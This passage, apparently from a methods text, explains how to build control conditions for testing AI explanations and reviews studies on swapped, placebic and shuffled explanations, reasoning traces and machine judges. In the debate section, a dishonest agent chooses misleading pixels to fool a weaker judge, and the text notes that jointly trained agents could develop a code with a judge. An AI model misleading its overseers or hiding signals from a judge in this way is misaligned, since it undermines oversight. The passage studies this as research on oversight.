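A written explanation has no mask to randomise, so the experimenter has to decide which of its properties the control should keep. There are several ways to build such a control.

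For written explanations, the control can give each case an explanation that the same model wrote for another case. This keeps the style, length and confident tone but breaks the link with the case. The two cases should have the same predicted label, because otherwise the explanation may argue for a different answer from the model's. Shuffling all the explanations at random leaves, on average, one with its original case. To avoid this, the experimenter can put the cases in random order and give each one the next case's explanation.

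*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) used random descriptions as a control to check an automatic test of explanations. The explanations were short descriptions of what individual neurons in image classifiers respond to. An image generator drew pictures from each description, and the score was the probability that the neuron responded more strongly to one of these pictures than to an ordinary photo. For the network ResNet18, correct descriptions scored 0.98 on average. Descriptions of randomly chosen classes scored 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

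Swapping explanations between cases is harder when human readers can see the case. If a film review complains about slow songs and the explanation mentions a car chase, readers will notice the mismatch immediately. Swapping works best when the cases are similar or the explanations are general.

If explanations quote the text, the control can use the same template filled with random passages. The real explanation might be "The review is negative because it says the plot drags and the jokes fall flat." The control would keep the sentence but insert two random phrases from the same review, such as "the songs are lovely" and "I left the cinema". Because every quotation is genuine, this is the closest equivalent of a random highlight. Some controls will sound absurd, as this one does, and people may then trust the machine less than if it had explained nothing.

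**One control for written explanations is text of equal length without content.** The chess and nutrition studies used such placebic texts, although these were often shorter than the real explanations. Equal length matters because a longer text takes more time to read and may look more thorough. A suitable text could describe how carefully the model examined the review without mentioning the review's contents.

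**A control can shuffle or replace the words.** Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but destroys the sentences. People will see that something is wrong, and revealing words like "boring" remain visible, so this control mainly tests whether the explanation adds anything to a list of its own words. It suits machine readers better. *ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) replaced words in written explanations with random ones. The explanations were general hints for a model that had to find married couples in news text, or chemicals that cause diseases in scientific text. The figures are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

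| Explanations | Married couples | Chemicals and diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 49.7 |
| With random words | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Original | 63.5 | 52.4 |

On the married-couples task, random words produced a third of the improvement that real explanations did over no explanations. They may have helped by giving the model more features to learn from, which would mean that machines, too, can benefit from an explanation without understanding it. On the disease task, random words didn't help.

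Some tests need such a control because of how they score answers. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a question, read an explanation written by a language model, and answer again. They counted an explanation as useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right. This was true of 17.8% of explanations for yes-or-no questions and 15.3% of those for multiple-choice questions. But anyone who changes a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question will be right, whatever the reason for the change. Swapping explanations between similar questions would have shown how often people change their answers after reading any explanation.

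Many language models produce a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text, before they answer. These traces are long and usually lead to an explicit answer, so people can easily recognise a trace taken from another question. A better control is a justification of the same length that a model writes for the same answer without seeing the original trace. Half of the answers should be wrong. If people detect these errors equally well with the trace and with the justification, the trace helps them no more than an argument made up afterwards.

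The length-matched control is also useful again when people see only part of a trace. If software selects ten sentences from a trace of 500, the control is ten random sentences that form the same number of fragments and have roughly the same number of words.

### Machines as judges

Replacing people with a model makes it practical to test many controls. For example, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, and its first experiment used a small neural network as the judge. The network had to identify a handwritten digit from only four or six pixels of the image.

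Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for an incorrect one. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest agent could choose misleading pixels. The control was the judge's accuracy when shown randomly chosen pixels.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, all ten digits possible | Debate, both digits announced |
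|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the third column, the judge chose among all ten digits, as it did with random pixels. The advantage over random was 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six, even though an opponent had chosen half the pixels.

In the last column, both agents announced their digit beforehand and the judge chose only between those two. A guess would be right half the time, but the honest agent got credit for an image only if it could win against all nine possible lies. With a fixed set of random pixels, it would do so exactly when the judge rated the correct digit highest, so 48.2% and 59.4% are still reasonable baselines. The larger advantage probably comes from letting the honest agent choose different pixels to refute each lie.

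Irving and colleagues trained the judge on random pixels and didn't change it afterwards. The agents therefore couldn't develop a code with the judge, as a selector and predictor can when they train together.

This experiment can't show how people would respond to a debate. For later experiments with language models, the natural baseline is asking the judge directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises this work and reports that debate doesn't significantly outperform asking a weak language model directly, unless the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

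Machine judges have shown only limited agreement with human judges, as Hase and colleagues found with their trained observer. Joshi and colleagues scored explanations by how well they helped a language model answer related questions, and report that this score tracks usefulness to people better than the explaining model's own accuracy does. Training a model to raise the score helped readers only slightly. People found 2% more of its explanations useful and 4% fewer misleading.

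High agreement on individual answers isn't enough to validate a machine judge. Suppose people are right 60% of the time with random highlights and 75% with real ones, while a language model is right 90% and 91% of the time. The two will agree on most answers because both are usually right. But the real highlights would raise the model's accuracy by only one point, compared with fifteen for people, because the model does well even with random highlights. The experimenter should therefore give people and the model the same sample of cases in all conditions and check whether the differences between conditions match.

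Even a model that passes this check may respond differently from people to meaningless explanations. In the hotel review experiment, such explanations affected how much people trusted a machine, and a language model may react more strongly or not at all. If a model replaced people in the real-explanation condition but not in the control, the difference between judges would be mixed with the effect of the explanation, so both conditions need the same kind of judge.
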